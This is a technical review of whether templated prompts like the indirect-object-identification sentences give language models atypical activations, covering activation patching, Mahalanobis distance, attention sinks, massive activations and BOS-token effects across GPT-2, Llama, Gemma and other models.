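# Short templated prompts and atypical activations in language models

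## Templated prompts and the ways an activation can be atypical

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out which computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) hold that people understand a network when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Yet much of the field's evidence about language models comes from templated prompts, a narrow kind of input that researchers make by filling the slots of a sentence pattern with names, places or objects. These prompts may put a model into internal states that it rarely or never reaches on natural text, meaning text written for some purpose other than studying a model. If they do, a mechanism found on templates would be a poor guide to what the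 model does the rest of the time.

### From one sentence to a dataset

The standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete the sentence with the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers.

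They built their dataset from 15 patterns. One is "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to A", where A and B stand for names and the model has to supply the last one. The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects come from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Each pattern also has a version with the two opening names swapped. A hundred names give 9,900 ordered pairs for every pattern, so the dataset can grow very large while its grammar still comes from the same 15 patterns.

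A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wang and colleagues filled the slots in each pattern only with single-token words, so all sentences from one pattern have the same length and the same grammatical role at each position. The sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens. "John" is at positions 4 and 10, and the model must produce the answer after "to" at position 14. These numbers stay the same when the names are Alice and Bob.

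Researchers want this control mainly because it gives them matched pairs. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" alters only one of the 14 tokens, but the correct answer becomes "John". In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on both sentences, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes. Copying has no effect if the component carries only information the two sentences share, such as that they are in English or that somebody gives somebody a drink. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several such swaps for the IOI sentence, each of which isolates a different property. Replacing a name throughout the sentence points to where the model represents that name's identity. Exchanging the giver and the receiver points to the components that track who receives. Equal length matters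 because the researcher must know which positions in the two sentences correspond.

One-token answers are simple to score, usually by the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a candidate next token before converting scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the correct name's logit was higher than the other name's by 3.56 on average, and that it was higher 99.3% of the time. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends logit difference over plain probability, partly because probability can miss components that lower the model's preference for the right answer.

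Aligned positions also make averages meaningful. If position ten always holds the repeated name, a component's average output there describes its typical response to repeated names. In a set of unrelated sentences, the average at position ten would mix outputs for verbs, commas and word fragments.

Templates are still normal practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied models of up to 7 billion parameters. They built their subject–verb agreement prompts from 47 noun pairs and 8 prepositions, and their pronoun prompts from 20 noun pairs, 20 locations and 12 verbs. They kept only the prompt pairs that the model answered correctly by a clear margin. This filter is sensible for studying a mechanism that works, but it moves the dataset further from the mix of easy and hard cases in natural text.

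### The parts of the model and the tools

GPT-2 small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. Each layer then adds its output to this running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Here, "activation" usually means the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer.

Each layer contains attention heads (12 in GPT-2 small), which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. For a given token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and the tokens before it, then returns a weighted average of the information at those positions.

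Some models, including Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, receive a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the first position by default. The first token, whether or not it is BOS, often draws a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning. Such a token is called an attention sink. Its activation commonly has extremely large values in a few dimensions, known as massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) report from earlier work that early feed-forward layers produce these values.

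A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct each of a model's activations from a small subset of learned directions, called features. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2 use at most 64 of 3,072 features per token. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something meaningful that the model represents. They often measure reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error divided by the variance of the activations. An SAE trained on ordinary text might reconstruct a strange activation badly, so its error could help detect atypical inputs.

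A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. Wang and colleagues propose one for IOI with 26 attention heads. Researchers test such claims mainly by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something uninformative and measuring how far performance falls. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, but later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Their reference set kept the sentence patterns but used three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice. They averaged within each pattern separately because the same position can hold a name in one pattern and a preposition in another.

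### What a pretraining context looks like

Pretraining text is formatted differently from short templated prompts. GPT-2 accepts contexts of up to 1,024 tokens, and developers often fill such contexts by joining documents end to end with a separator between them. Delisle and Tan built 2,049-token contexts this way for Pythia-160M, a small open research model, using end-of-sequence tokens to join the texts. A document in a packed context can begin after hundreds of unrelated tokens.

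The IOI prompt occupies only positions 1 to 14, so one in 14 of its activations comes from a first token, compared with one in 1,024 for a full GPT-2 context. Every prompt in the dataset repeats a name, and in the Mary and John example the name recurs only six tokens later. Researchers score only the prediction after the last token, whereas pretraining scores the prediction at every position. These differences are reasons to check whether the activations are unusual, but they don't prove that they are.

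### Which distribution, and which kind of departure

Researchers tend to express the worry by calling an input "off distribution", which is meaningful only relative to a reference population. Zhang and Nanda describe a swap of names as in-distribution because the original IOI templates could also have produced the altered sentence. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use "natural" for activations on which no researcher has intervened. Liu and Chen take their own benchmark prompts, including templated ones, as the sample of natural runs. Each choice suits its paper, but all three treat an unmodified templated prompt as natural, so these comparisons cannot show whether templated prompts differ from pretraining text, which is the reference that matters for the present question.

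"Off distribution" can mean three different things, and each can be true without the others. The text may be improbable. Individual activation vectors may lie outside the range that pretraining text produces. Or each vector may be ordinary, but the dataset may contain different kinds of vector in unusual proportions.

### Improbable text

Wang and colleagues used clearly improbable text in a side experiment. To check how certain heads behave outside IOI, they drew 100 tokens uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and then repeated the whole sequence. People don't write text like this, and the model cannot predict any of the first 100 tokens from the ones before it.

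The measure that detects this is the probability the model gives to each token in turn. For a text of n tokens the average surprise is

−(1/n) Σ log p(token t | tokens before t),

and the comparison should be with pretraining text at the same positions. A model has little to go on at the start of any text, so a 14-token prompt will show a higher average surprise than a long article even when there is nothing odd about its wording.

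IOI sentences are very unlike random tokens. Their grammar is plain, and GPT-2 small gives the correct final name an average probability of 49%, according to Wang and colleagues, so at least the completion is not unlikely under the model. A limitation that matters more for templates is that the score is computed for each text separately. A thousand sentences about people handing things to each other in shops could all pass, although no thousand consecutive sentences of a pretraining corpus look like that.

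### Vectors outside the usual range

Some interventions seem to push individual activations outside the range that ordinary text produces. One older form of activation patching corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens, scaled to three times the embeddings' standard deviation. Zhang and Nanda tried it on the IOI sentence. An early attention head that helps on clean prompts by signalling that a name has occurred before now appeared to harm performance, and it largely stopped attending to the earlier name. They take this as tentative evidence that the noise breaks the model's internal mechanisms. When they instead replaced one name with another, the later heads that copy the answer kept their normal attention patterns, with the two names' roles reversed.

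A vector can fall outside the range of natural activations even when each of its coordinates is within its usual range. Grant and colleagues prove this with a simple geometric example. If natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its rim, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching does something similar whenever it overwrites only part of a vector. Because these cases all involve a researcher's intervention, they don't show whether a plain IOI prompt, run without any tampering, produces out-of-range vectors.

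The simplest detector is the norm, the length of the vector, which picks up massive activations at once. It will miss a vector of normal length that points in an unusual direction. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring distance in units of the reference set's own spread:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here x is the activation under test, μ is the mean of the reference activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. A step of a given size adds more to the distance along directions in which the reference activations vary less. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes this version, with a single mean for the whole reference set, as the one to use when the data have no class labels. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) points out that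 if the reference activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a larger distance corresponds exactly to a lower likelihood. For the present purpose, the reference set would be activations on pretraining text, with a separate mean and covariance for each layer, much as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) fits them to a set of trusted inputs.

A single Gaussian describes activations poorly when they form clusters. *Rainproof* (2022) makes this objection for text generation, where the hidden features have several centres and the overall mean may lie in a gap between them. First-token activations are an obvious cluster. Suppose they make up a fraction p of the reference vectors and all lie at nearly the same point, far from the rest. That direction then contributes about (1 − p)/p to the d² of each first token, however far away the cluster is. For contexts of 1,024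 tokens, this contribution is 1,023, while the average d² over the whole reference set equals the number of dimensions, 768 for GPT-2 small. A first token would therefore look highly atypical in an encyclopaedia article as well as in a templated prompt. A fair comparison uses reference activations from the same token position.

A large distance is also weak evidence of harm. If a shift v lies in the null space of the next weight matrix W, then Wv = 0, so W(x + v) = Wx and the matrix's output is unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, and reserve "pernicious" for divergence that activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. To test whether distance can separate the two, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. They computed the Mahalanobis distance in a reduced space of 200 dimensions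 and added a term for whatever fell outside it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, this measure ranged from 0.32 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.82 on an agreement task in GPT-2. Their result concerns interventions in models with planted pathways, but the same caution applies to templated prompts, where an unusual activation is a reason to look for a different mechanism but not proof of one.

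### Ordinary vectors in unusual proportions

On the third claim, a dataset of templated prompts can be unusual as a whole even if every activation in it closely resembles activations from pretraining text. For example, the activations at first tokens and repeated names may look like those at the same kinds of tokens in pretraining text, but the dataset contains a much higher proportion of these tokens than a pretraining corpus does.

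The dataset's mean and its principal components detect this. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of activations varies most, and the PC1 share is the fraction of the total variance that lies along it. Take the clump of first-token vectors again. Let D be its distance from the centre of the other vectors, and let σ² be the total variance of those others. The gap between the two groups adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance, all of it along one line, so that the PC1 share is roughly

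p(1 − p)D² / (p(1 − p)D² + σ²).

If D² is 1,000 times σ², a made-up ratio, the share is about 98% for prompts of 14 tokens and about 49% for contexts of 1,024 tokens. The two kinds of vector are identical in both cases, and only their proportions differ. The mean also moves towards the clump, by D/14 in the short prompts and by D/1,024 in the long contexts.

Real activations behave this way in at least some models. In a sample of Wikipedia text, Delisle and Tan found a PC1 share of 96.7% at the middle layer of GPT-2. The share fell to 3.9% when they left out the first position of each sequence, which removed at most 128 of the 9,811 vectors.

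FVU also depends on the mixture of tokens in the dataset, because its denominator is the variance of that dataset's activations. An SAE could reconstruct each kind of token equally well in two datasets and still get different scores if their mixtures differed. Prompt-level alarms can fail for a related reason. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system that screens inputs to language models, averages an input's token vectors before computing a Mahalanobis distance. The first token has a weight of one fourteenth in the average for an IOI prompt, but almost none in the average for a long document. If its vector is extreme, a short prompt could therefore set off the alarm even when every vector is normal for its position.

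Templated prompts can also skew mean ablation. Wang and colleagues note that mean ablation removes the information that varies across the reference set and keeps whatever is constant. In a templated reference set, much is constant, including the grammar, the length and the presence of people's names. A component that signals "a name comes next" would still signal it after ablation, so it would look unimportant. Using an average over pretraining text instead would remove that signal.

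### The step from templates to natural text

This matters when researchers infer from a component's importance on templated prompts that it does the same job in natural text. Heimersheim and Nanda write that activation patching supports no statements about the model's behaviour outside the prompts used for it. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) observes that researchers typically construct one dataset for a task and treat the resulting circuit as the mechanism for that task. Even the choice of template can change the result, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

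Of the three kinds of departure, improbable wording alone does little to weaken the inference, since a head may handle an odd sentence exactly as it handles a normal one. Out-of-range vectors would be the most serious finding, because training never shaped the component for such inputs, and its behaviour on them might have no counterpart in natural text. Unusual proportions leave the observed behaviour real, but they distort the averages and variance scores researchers use to judge a component's importance, and they hide how rare the behaviour may be elsewhere.

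The inference can also fail when activations are typical in every sense. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads are polysemantic, so a single head may serve several unrelated functions. A head that copies names in every IOI sentence might do something different on most of a web page, even if its activations are ordinary in both places.

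## What the attention computation implies for first tokens and repeated tokens

Templated prompts contain many first tokens and repeated names, and whether these matter depends on how a model computes their activations. Only attention moves information between tokens, so we can answer part of the question from the attention formula without running an experiment.

### What a head does with the first token

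For the token at position t, an attention head returns

y(t) = Σ_{i ≤ t} a(t,i) · W_V x_i.

Here x_i is the residual-stream vector at position i, after the layer has rescaled it to a standard length. The learned matrix W_V turns x_i into a value vector, which holds the information the head can pass on. To set the weights, the head computes a score s(t,i), the dot product of a query vector made from x_t and a key vector made from x_i. A softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

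a(t,i) = exp s(t,i) / Σ_{j ≤ t} exp s(t,j).

Both sums stop at t because a causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones.

At position 1 the sum has only one term, so a(1,1) = 1 whatever the score, and y(1) = W_V x_1. This holds for every head in the layer. As Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the whole attention layer therefore multiplies x_1 by a single matrix at this position, and that matrix is the same in every prompt. Later tokens receive a mixture of value vectors that depends on the text before them.

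The first token's activation therefore depends only on that token, at every layer. "When" has the same activation at the start of an IOI sentence as at the start of any pretraining context. In a model that receives a BOS token, the first activation is the same for all inputs. This means a short templated prompt can make first-token activations too common, but not out of range, provided that some pretraining contexts began with the same token.

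The positions just after the first are also unusual, though less so. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, use a simplified model in which all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity α to a common direction. The expected squared length of the head's output is then

α² + (1 − α²) Σ a(t,i)².

When attention averages value vectors, their components along the common direction add up, while the other components tend to cancel. The sum of squared attention weights is 1 for the first token and 1/t for a token that attends equally to t positions. Peng and colleagues measured the first layer's attention output in Llama-3.1-8B without BOS and found an average length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.66 at the ninth and 0.59 at the sixty-fifth. Three quarters of this drop occurs by the ninth token. Most of an IOI prompt falls within these first nine tokens,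 compared with about 1% of a full GPT-2 context.

Short prompts also inflate the usual measure of a sink, which is the average attention a token receives from itself and all later tokens. If a head spreads its attention equally, the token at position t gives the first token a weight of 1/t. This weight averages 0.23 over a 14-token prompt, but only 0.007 over 1,024 tokens. A head with no preference among tokens can therefore look like a weak sink head on a short template.

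### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun and colleagues traced the next steps in Llama and Qwen models. The fixed matrix pushes nearly all first tokens towards the same direction, and one or two early feed-forward networks amplify whatever points that way. In Llama 2 7B it is the network in the second layer. These networks multiply two projections of their input, and for a few output dimensions the two projections are almost parallel, so that the product behaves like a square. In such a dimension the output is roughly

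λ (s · x)²,

where s is the trigger direction, shared by all the affected dimensions, and λ is very large. A vector that lies along s produces a massive activation. Most other vectors produce almost nothing.

When Sun and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at the first position in seven models, at least 98.4% produced massive activations. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data, so ordinary opening words such as "When" or "After" should produce massive activations too. These activations persist in the residual stream until one or a few late layers add similar values with the opposite sign, so they affect comparisons at middle layers much more than comparisons at the end of the network.

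The next attention layer rescales the first token's vector before using it. Because a few coordinates are huge, rescaling shrinks the rest towards zero, so the result is almost the same whatever the first word was. The key computed from it is therefore almost constant too. Heads whose queries lie close to that key give the first token a high score from nearly every position, which makes it an attention sink.

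Interventions support the claim that self-attention starts this process in these models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that when the token at index 10 in Llama-2 could no longer attend to earlier positions, it immediately became a new sink. Amplifying the variance of a token's attention output also produced a sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the token at position 16 to attend only to itself in five models. The share of heads that gave this token an average weight above 0.3 rose from 0.1% to 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and from zero to 47% in Pythia-1B. Applying the change to only three early layers kept at least 90% of the effect. Altering the position information in the first token's key hardly weakened the sink in any model.

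The effect was much smaller in Mistral-7B, with a rise from 4% to 15%. Peng and colleagues find that this model's sink depends on the BOS token itself. They attribute this to training with a sliding attention window, which soon excludes the first token, so the model never learns to rely on that token's position.

Attention sinks can also persist when massive activations shrink. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and in one they normalised each block's output as well as its input. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Strong attention to the first token of a template therefore does not show that the token has a massive activation.

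### GPT-2's different route

Much template research uses GPT-2 small, whose sink has a different origin. The sink depends on the learned position vectors in GPT-2's input and on a learned constant in its queries, the query bias b_Q. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, expand the score and isolate the term

b_Q · W_K x_i,

where W_K is the matrix that makes keys. This term depends on the token receiving attention but not on the token giving it, so it can raise one position's score from everywhere at once.

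The term is exceptionally large for position 1. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position vector into a vector with extreme values in three of its 768 coordinates, and W_K and the query bias weight those coordinates heavily in most later layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues checked this on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first token, over layers 4 to 11.

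| Change to the model | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Zeroing the first token's word vector | 0.561 |
| Zeroing three random columns of the key matrix | 0.563 |
| Zeroing the three columns for the extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Skipping all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Zeroing the query bias in every layer | 0.251 |
| Removing all position vectors | 0.099 |
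| Giving the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |

Zeroing the word vector changes almost nothing, so the sink should form on a template's first token whatever the word is. With the change in the last row, the first token still attends only to itself, but the sink nearly disappears. GPT-2 therefore differs from the Llama account, because an unmixed attention output is evidently not enough to form the sink without the right position vector.

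None of these ingredients is necessary for sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point to earlier findings of sinks in models without query biases, models without feed-forward networks and models without position encodings. They conclude that training produces sinks using whatever components an architecture has. So in template studies, a first-token effect in GPT-2 small may have a different cause in Llama, and a correction designed for one model may fail in the other.

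### Full stops and line breaks

Some tokens later in a text are amplified in the same way as first tokens. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, the embeddings of delimiters such as full stops and newlines are nearly parallel to the scaling weights of the early normalisation steps, so they are unusually large after normalisation. In several early heads, the delimiter then attends mainly to itself, regardless of what precedes it. Its attention output is therefore close to its own value vector, as if it stood alone, and the same feed-forward network amplifies it.

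Kiya and colleagues are more cautious. They forced sinks to appear in the middle of a text, but they leave open whether sinks that occur there naturally have the same explanation. If they do, punctuation and newlines are a second relevant difference between templates and natural text. The sentence about Mary and John has one comma and no full stop or newline, whereas a long pretraining context has many of each. A templated dataset would then contain too many massive activations at first tokens and too few elsewhere.

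### What sinks may be for

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks limit how much information tokens exchange. Each attention layer averages value vectors, and over many layers and long contexts this can make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful, a problem they call over-mixing. Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend somewhere even when doing so isn't useful, and attending to a sink is nearly harmless. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) supports this, reporting that the entries in a sink token's value vector vary much less than those in other tokens' value vectors.

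The algebra is short. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) starts from the approximation that the first token's value vector is zero, which gives

y(t) ≈ (1 − a(t,1)) × (the weighted average over the other tokens).

In that case, the more weight the head puts on the first token, the less it adds. At a weight of 0.9, it adds only a tenth of what it otherwise would. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that acts this way. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS, whose value vector is the smallest in their example.

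They also changed one word in a Gemma 7B prompt, "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread more widely through the other tokens' activations when they left out BOS. This fits their theory. But Gemma expects a BOS token, so leaving it out also puts the model in an unfamiliar state.

Sun and colleagues see sinks as a learned substitute for a gate, one that lets heads concentrate on nearby words. When they gave each head an explicit gate that depended on the current activation, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, with no loss in prediction quality. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) cautions that it remains unclear how gating suppresses sinks. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, and the share of heads with sinks fell to 13.0%.

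Both groups agree that a sink reduces a head's contribution, but they disagree about why this is useful. Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks after training on longer contexts. Sun and colleagues found that sinks changed little when they raised the maximum length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and collapsed when the loss left out early positions. These results favour their emphasis on short-range prediction. The gated models show that a network doesn't need sinks if it has another way to reduce a head's contribution. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites a proof that some tasks require sinks, and Ran-Milo and colleagues describe such results as applying to certain attention computations.

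There may also be more than one kind of sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) analyses sinks whose value vector is not close to zero. If every token attends only to such a sink, the head adds the same vector to each token, which leaves the differences between tokens intact.

On any of these accounts, a sink at the first token is normal. Standard training scores predictions near the start of each context, and the experiment with late positions suggests that these early predictions are a major reason sinks form. Training has therefore shaped how a model processes a 14-token prompt, even if such early positions make up a small share of its training data.

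### A run of identical tokens

Repetition can produce the state of a first token at later positions. Suppose that every token in a prompt is the same word, so that x_i = x for all i. The weights sum to one, and therefore

y(t) = Σ a(t,i) · W_V x = W_V x · Σ a(t,i) = W_V x.

However the head distributes its attention across the run, the result is the same as for a first token. The feed-forward network gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so the next layer also receives identical inputs. The same holds for every layer up to the last, so every token in the run has the activation that the word would have alone.

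If the repeated word produces a massive activation at the first position, it produces one at every position. The first token does not stand out, because all keys carry the same content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) proves that a model without position encoding gives each of t repeated tokens an attention weight of 1/t. The same paper finds no first-token sink for repeated tokens in Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. A run of one repeated token can therefore have massive activations at every position without an attention sink.

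The identity is exact when nothing precedes the run and position does not enter the token vectors. Llama, Mistral and Qwen meet the second condition because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to position. This changes the weights a(t,i), which cancel out, but leaves the value vectors unchanged.

A BOS token or other prefix violates the first condition. Let m be a head's total attention weight on the prefix. The output is then (1 − m) W_V x plus the prefix's contribution. If no value vector is longer than r, the output is at most 2rm away from W_V x. If the head weights all tokens equally, m is k/(k + n) after k prefix tokens and n copies. With a single BOS token as the prefix, BOS therefore gets a third of the weight at the second copy and about 1% at the hundredth.

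Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, prove a more general version of this result that allows unequal attention weights. With n copies of a token, the difference between the last copy's representation and that of a lone token shrinks in one layer at least as fast as a constant divided by n. The difference also goes to zero after any fixed number of layers. The constant can be large, however, and they needed 450 to 4,000 repetitions to induce sinks in four models, so a name that occurs twice is far from this limit.

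GPT-2 breaks the second condition. Its input at position i is e + p_i, where e is the word's vector and p_i the position vector. Leaving aside normalisation, the first layer returns

W_V e + Σ a(t,i) · W_V p_i,

and the second term changes with t. Only position 1 has the position vector on which GPT-2's sink depends. This explains why *When Attention Sink Emerges* finds that GPT-2 keeps its first-token sink even on a run of identical tokens. The repetition result is thus weakest in the model family where IOI research began.

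### What carries over to templates

The tokens in a template differ, so the identity does not apply to them. A small example shows how much of it remains. Take the prompt A B C A B C with no BOS and no position information. Write a, b and c for the three value vectors and let a first-layer head attend equally to all available positions. Its outputs are

- position 1: a
- position 2: (a + b)/2
- position 3: (a + b + c)/3
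- position 4: (2a + b + c)/4
- position 5: (2a + 2b + c)/5
- position 6: (a + b + c)/3

The first A gets all of its output from its own value vector, and the second A gets half. With more blocks, the share falls to 3/7, then 4/10, and approaches one third. Repeating the block makes A less like a first token, the opposite of what happens in a run of one word.

The last token of each block has the same output every time, as positions 3 and 6 show. This also holds for unequal weights, as long as scores depend only on the words, because every complete block adds the same terms to the numerator and denominator of the softmax. The match is exact only in the first layer, because the copies of A and B already differ when they enter the second.

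The output also never mixes more than three different vectors, however long the prompt is. The formula of Peng and colleagues adds the weights of identical tokens before squaring the sum. With α² set to ¼, a made-up value, the expected squared length of the output is 1 for a first token. At the end of a block it is 0.5 after any number of repeats, the same as for the third token of an ordinary text. For a token that attends equally to 300 different words, it is 0.25.

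An IOI sentence has far less repetition. At the second "John", in position 10, a head with equal weights puts 2/10 of its attention on the two copies together and 1/10 on each of the other eight tokens. The sum of squared weights is 0.12, compared with 0.10 for ten different words. With the same α², the squared length rises from 0.325 to 0.34, about 2% of the way to a first token's squared length. The repeated name therefore has a much smaller effect than early position.

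Real heads do not attend equally to all positions. A head at the second "John" that attends almost entirely to the first would return nearly a single value vector, as at position 1. But the early feed-forward networks receive the combined output of all heads, and the other heads still mix in "store" and "went". In GPT-2, the two copies of "John" also have different position vectors.

Kiya and colleagues come closest to testing the intermediate case. They inserted one different token near the start of a 64-token run, and in Llama-3.2-3B the massive activations subsided at the positions after it. The pattern was weaker in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B and depended more on which tokens they chose. In a typical IOI sentence, the token at position 2 already differs from the first.

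## Measurements of activation variance by position and prompt length

If the distortion from short prompts comes from their high share of first tokens rather than from unusual tokens, its size depends on how far first-token activations lie from the rest and on whether later tokens are just as extreme. Delisle and Tan measured this most directly, although they used Wikipedia text and no templates. They ran the test already described for GPT-2 on six models, including GPT-2, with up to 128 passages per model. Each passage had at most 128 tokens, and the average was just under 80 if all 128 passages were used.

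| Model | Input | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, first token left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Default | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Default (with BOS) | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Default (with BOS) | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | No BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Default | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Pythia-160M | Default | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Default | 95.7% | 91.6% |

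The 14.9% figure for Gemma excludes all special tokens. Excluding only the first slot of each sequence gave 66.7%, probably because padding had pushed BOS out of that slot in the shorter passages.

In GPT-2, and in Llama with its usual BOS token, about 1.3% of the tokens produce almost the whole effect. In Qwen and the two Pythia models, PC1 remains dominant even without the first tokens. However, when PC1's share of the variance, s, is close to 100%, it changes little even if the variance along PC1 drops substantially. The ratio s/(1 − s), which compares the variance along PC1 with the variance in all other directions combined, makes the first tokens' contribution clearer. Removing them lowers this ratio from about 770 to 310 in Qwen and from 12 to 7 in Pythia-160M. First tokens therefore supply a large part of the dominant variance in these models too, but the remaining outliers are enough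 to keep PC1 dominant.

The PC1 share also varies with depth. In a separate run on Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that it was 94% at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and only 11% at layer 23, the last before the output.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work that found massive activations after the first token, on delimiters and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "of" and "from". The sentence about Mary and John contains an "and", so a template can have a second outlier in some models. These later outliers may point in the same direction as the first. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that, in a speech-recognition model built on Llama, sink tokens in the middle of a sequence were closely aligned with BOS from the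 second layer on. If this holds more widely, leaving out the first token removes one member of the cluster without changing the direction of PC1.

### Moving and removing the BOS token

Removing BOS from the prompt has opposite effects in Llama and Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, the outliers are almost all at BOS when it is present. Without BOS, the PC1 share s rises slightly, and it stays high even when the first token is excluded from the measurement. Excluding that token lowers the ratio s/(1 − s) from 56 to 10, so the first word supplies about four fifths of the dominant variance and some later tokens supply the rest. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant direction disappears when BOS is removed, and no other token produces it. Owen and colleagues also find that BOS is important in Gemma, though its influence varies with model generation and size.

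To separate the effect of the BOS token from that of the first position, Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the token at position 16 in 100 Wikipedia sequences of 64 tokens. They counted sink heads, again using a threshold of 0.3. In Llama-2-7B, the first position was still a sink in 92% of heads, almost as many as before the swap, and BOS was a sink at its new position in 76%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 89% and 43%. In Mistral-7B, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 98% to 17%, and the share with a sink at BOS was 64%. The massive activations followed a similar pattern. A Llama model can therefore have two outliers when BOS is moved, one at the first position and one at the BOS token.

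Removing BOS affects Llama mainly in its first two layers. Peng and colleagues found that the share of heads with a first-token sink in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 93.7% to 89.4% across the whole network, but hardly changed from the third layer onwards (95.4% with BOS, 95.35% without). In Mistral-7B it fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Omitting BOS from a templated prompt therefore changes Llama's early layers slightly and its middle layers very little, at least at the first position, but removes the first-token sink from almost every layer of Mistral.

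In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) kept the BOS token in LLaMA3-8B but removed the first layer's feed-forward output at that position. The BOS vector then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, instead of growing to about a hundred times their length, and no attention sink formed. They also measured how evenly the activations spread over different directions, using an entropy that is near zero when one direction dominates. The entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits, compared with a drop to 0.02 in the intact model. In this model, the first layer's feed-forward output at BOS therefore causes the concentration of variance. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build their massive activations in several stages, and the effect disappeared only when the researchers removed all of them.

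### How pretraining changes the result

Barbero and colleagues trained small Llama-style models (about 120 million parameters) under different rules for the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. They tested the models on 100 validation texts with and without this token. Some models used intra-document masking, which prevents a token from attending to earlier documents packed into the same context.

| BOS in training | Test input | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
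|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Always first in the context | BOS and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Always first in the context | Text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| Before each document, with masking | BOS and text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Before each document, with masking | Text only | 50.2% | 2.68 |

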